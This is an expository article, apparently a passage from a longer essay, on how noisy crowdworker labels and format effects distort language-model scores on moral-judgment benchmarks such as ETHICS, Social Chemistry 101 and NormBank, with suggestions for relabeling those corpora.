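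One situation can also have several rules with different labels, so a single verdict on it can't match them all. For the person who punched a thieving friend, one rule is that it's wrong to injure people and another is that it's OK to want revenge.

The scores suggest a problem with the Social Chemistry 101 test. All six models scored between 30% and 32% on it, but they ranged from 67% to 84% on ETHICS. If the models did badly because they lacked knowledge, GPT-5 should have beaten GPT-4o-mini, which scored 31%.

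The researchers later ran a larger test with 400 items per collection and a revised prompt. GPT-5's score on Social Chemistry 101 rose to 51.9%, a change more than four times its standard error. The model's knowledge of norms presumably didn't improve between the two runs, so most of the rise must have come from the prompt or the scoring. Llama-3.3-70B scored higher than GPT-5, at 56.8%. On Moral Stories, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.9%, no better than chance, although even GPT-4o-mini had a perfect score in the first test. That result also looks more like a problem with the format than a lack of knowledge about norms.

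GPT-5's ETHICS score fell to 67.4% in the second run, but the first run used only commonsense judgments and the second used the benchmark's other four categories. In one of those four, models had to say whether a character trait applied to a person. The correct answer was "no" 88.3% of the time, and GPT-5 scored 40%.

An ill-posed task therefore best explains the 30% score. Bad labels can't explain the rise to 52%, because both runs used labels from the same corpus, but they may limit how much higher any model could score. GPT-5 may also lack some knowledge of norms. To find out how much, researchers would have to show it the rule's action and the five-point scale, and count how many of its errors were off by only one level.

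### What wrong labels do to a score

The effect of wrong labels is easiest to calculate when there are only two possible answers. A label is wrong if it differs from the answer that most people in a specified population would give.

Suppose a label is correct with probability *q*, a model is correct with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability *aq*. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give, and this has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). The model's expected score is therefore:

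*score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)*

When the model and the label disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The label is wrong with probability *a*(1 − *q*) and the model with probability *q*(1 − *a*), so the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. The table shows the results when 85% of the labels are correct.

| Model's true accuracy | Score against the labels | Share of disagreements in which the label is wrong |
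|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 77% |
| 90% | 78.0% | 61% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 35% |

If 15% of a corpus's yes-or-no labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would score only 85%. The wrong labels would also shrink a five-point difference in true accuracy between two models to 3.5 points in their scores. For a model that is right 95% of the time, about three-quarters of its apparent errors would be labeling mistakes.

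The true accuracy that a score implies therefore depends on how many of the labels are correct. GPT-5's 82% on ETHICS would imply a true accuracy of about 96% if 85% of the labels were correct, but about 86% if 95% were. With 100 items, the score also has a margin of error of seven or eight points.

If the errors are independent, no model can be expected to score above *q*. Correct answers can match at most 85% of the labels, because only 85% of the labels are correct. Any further agreement requires giving the same wrong answers as the annotators. A score well above *q* therefore suggests that the model has learned their errors, either from their other labels or from the test itself.

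For example, Delphi matched 92.8% of its test labels. If only 85% of those labels were correct (a hypothetical figure), Delphi would have reproduced the wrong answer on at least 7.8% of the items, or about half of the mislabeled ones.

Scoring models against labels that contain errors can rank them in the wrong order. If annotators mislabeled 15% of items, a perfect model would score 85%. A model that gave the same wrong answers as the annotators on 10% of items, and was right on the rest, would score 95%. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues made a similar point about arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters* (2026). A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

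Independence between model and annotator errors is a strong assumption, though. Some items are hard for everyone, and models are trained on text written by people who share many of the annotators' misconceptions. Shared errors raise a model's score even if it never saw the annotators' work.

### How good the labels are

The formula requires an estimate of *q*. The best-known figure for a rule-of-thumb corpus comes from NormBank, where outside raters marked only 55% of the human entries correct, a smaller share than for entries from the newer GPT-3.

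Carelessness is probably not the main reason. Ziems and colleagues admitted only workers who got at least five of six test questions right, and wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 practice tasks. They also audited random samples of the finished work three times. They inspected more than 2,500 entries themselves and were satisfied with the quality.

They attributed the disagreements to differences in what people knew and believed, which they linked to age, profession and worldview. In their example, one worker knew that Cambodians honor their ancestors at Cambodian New Year and another apparently didn't. The raters decided by majority vote, which works badly for knowledge that few people have. If 30% of potential raters know the custom and three of them vote, those who know it will be in the majority only 22% of the time, so a correct entry would usually be marked wrong.

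The format may have raised the rejection rate, because workers earned a bonus for every condition they added and each extra condition gave raters something else to dispute. Ziems and colleagues also wrote that NormBank's norms have answers that a majority can agree describe what people expect, which is hard to reconcile with a majority rejecting nearly half of the sample.

NormBank also provides a real case of a model scoring above the apparent quality of the labels. After training on the corpus, RoBERTa matched 75.4% of the labels on entries it had not seen. If only 55% of the labels were right, it must have learned many of the workers' errors. More likely, the raters were too harsh and the true figure is well above 55%, though RoBERTa may still have learned some of the workers' habits.

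For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues had new workers label existing rules without seeing the conversations that had prompted them. Agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.72 across the types of label, where 1 is perfect. It was weaker, at least by a stricter measure, on how serious it is to break a rule and how many people accept it. The researchers expected this, because one person's "bad" may be another's "horrible". Raters also judged 17% of the human-written rules they checked to be improperly formed.

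A small trained model, ALBERT, predicted the corpus's labels better than people did. Its estimates of seriousness correlated at 0.59 with the labels, compared with 0.30 for human raters. Its estimates of how many people accept a rule correlated at 0.44, compared with 0.17 for the raters.

Most of the gap can be explained without assuming that the model learned the annotators' errors. Suppose each rating combines a widely shared opinion with one person's quirks. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.30, a model that predicted the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of √0.30, or about 0.55, with either person's ratings. For acceptance, the equivalent figure is 0.41. ALBERT's correlations were only slightly above these two figures.

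Beating individual people at predicting labels is therefore different from scoring above *q*, and doesn't require learning anyone's mistakes. People still did better than ALBERT at judging whether a chatbot's reply agreed with a rule, a task that required understanding the conversation.

### How flaws spread to new datasets

Errors in one corpus can also affect tests that seem independent of it. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 datasets and found that 27 were linked by shared or imitated material. Most of these trace back to ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 or Scruples, a collection of real-life dilemmas from Reddit. All three rely mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers.

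Some of the flaws concern who supplied the judgments. ETHICS, for example, published no demographic information about its workers. It is also supposed to test ethical theories such as utilitarianism, but it left crowdworkers to turn much of the theory into examples. Clausen and colleagues thought many of the resulting examples were closer to etiquette or personal preference.

Later datasets can make these origins harder to see. MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, took moral questions from ETHICS, and OpenAI then had MMLU translated into other languages. The translated moral questions were still about American standards as of 2020. Global-MMLU, a further multilingual version, took 10 of its 14 human-translated languages from OpenAI's version. A model's score on moral questions in another language may therefore measure how well it predicts what Americans thought.

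This also means good results on several benchmarks may not be separate evidence. A model that has learned the habits of Social Chemistry 101's workers could do well on Moral Stories and the Commonsense Norm Bank for the same reason. NormBank is one of the 18 datasets that Clausen and colleagues classed as independent.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when a model and people agree, their reasons may differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS and had three people judge each one and, for most types of item, choose reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict between 88.3% and 88.9% of the time.

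Any two of the people agreed 88.1% of the time. The models seem to reach that level, but they were compared with the majority, which is easier to match than one person. With three people and two possible answers, 88.1% agreement between pairs means that each person sided with the majority about 94% of the time, although that figure is inflated because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

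People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth says they don't have to because they stole the car. All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all items about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also appealed to promises more often than models did.

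A difference like this could matter in a new case. If the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but there would be no theft to object to. A model that had rejected the original excuse only because of the theft might now accept it. Machidon and colleagues did not test such changes, and they cautioned that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

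People's reasons also varied widely. When they chose the moral principles behind an excuse, the average overlap between two people was 0.265, where 1 means identical choices. The average overlap between a person and a model was 0.235. The models' choices clearly differed from people's overall, but on a given item, a model and a person agreed nearly as much as two people did. The study had only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background.

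Kilov and colleagues found another way that familiar tests can overstate models' ability. On 12 published scenarios, raters judged six models at least as good as an ordinary person at every part of moral reasoning tested, including picking out the facts that mattered. When the researchers wrote new scenarios and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them.

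### Whether rewording still changes verdicts

Kilov and colleagues also cited earlier work on models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets. Researchers could reverse these models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content, which suggested that the models had learned which phrases tend to go with which labels.

Paraphrasing alone has much less effect on recent models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical decisions that involve competing values. Paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 3% that changed when the researchers repeated the same question. Decisions changed much more often, as they should, when the researchers reversed the values at stake.

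*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave both paraphrases the same verdict in at least nine of ten pairs, though ten pairs is a very small sample. Neither study used rules of thumb, but the old finding probably no longer holds for simple paraphrases.

Changing the point of view or the prompt format can still change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 37.9% of their Reddit dilemmas kept the same verdict through small edits but got a different one when told from another point of view. When they moved the instructions within the prompt or asked for the explanation before the verdict, verdicts matched across formats only 67.6% of the time. They chose cases with equal numbers of each type of verdict, so this rate may be lower than for typical posts. The models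 they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave firm verdicts on the basic scenarios but often reversed them when the researchers added emotional details or consequences. These reversals aren't always mistakes, because such details can be good reasons to change a verdict.

Clausen and colleagues recommended consistency as a measure partly because it doesn't need a correct answer. Consistency can show that a verdict doesn't depend on how a question is put, but not that the verdict is right or that anyone would agree with it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on its own moral arguments. Before training, swapping the order of two options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios. After training, that fell to 6.6%. But the model was still about as likely as before to side with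 whoever was telling the story, even when the researchers presented the same conflict from the other side.

### Error or information

Researchers can treat a disagreement between a model and the corpus as an error to remove or as information about how people differ, and the two approaches call for different fixes.

If the labels contain errors, the obvious fix is to collect more labels for each item. If each worker is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three workers is right about 94% of the time, and the majority of five about 97%. Researchers could save money by rechecking only the labels that several strong models dispute, plus a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, they would miss every case in which the models agree with a wrong label. The checkers shouldn't know which answer came from a model.

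Adding raters makes the majority label less accurate when most raters lack the relevant knowledge. Those who know the Cambodian custom would be in the majority 22% of the time with three raters, but only 8% of the time with eleven. A large relabeling project with American workers could therefore remove correct entries about other cultures while making the corpus look cleaner. It would be more effective to recruit raters who know the custom than to increase the number of raters.

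Other disagreements have nothing to do with knowledge. In one of Machidon and colleagues' items, a seller says they deserve a customer's recommendation because they sold the customer a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, but the frontier models did not. The people may have judged the claim by ordinary give-and-take, and the models by what the customer strictly owed. Other people might well agree with the models, and three votes are too few to show how many would.

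If disagreement is informative, researchers should keep every answer, along with some details about who gave it, and measure how well a model predicts how the answers split. Calling the result "agreement" instead of "accuracy", as Clausen and colleagues recommended, would make clear that the labels are opinions.

Researchers can partly test which approach fits. They could ask the same people again a few weeks later, since someone who made a careless mistake will often answer differently. They could then explain any unfamiliar custom and see who changes their mind. Disagreements that survive both steps are probably real differences in judgment, and overwriting them would destroy information.

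Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have a label from only one worker, so nobody can tell whether a given label is a mistake, a minority view or what nearly everyone thinks. Under either approach, repairing the corpus means collecting new labels from people. Relabeling 2,000 rules with ten people each would take 20,000 judgments and provide a usable test, but it would not correct the copies of those labels in other datasets. Until someone does this, there is a good case for keeping the rules and situations but no longer using the single labels as an answer key. NormBank is easier to repair, because researchers could pick out the entries about Cambodian New Year and send them to Cambodians without relabeling the rest.
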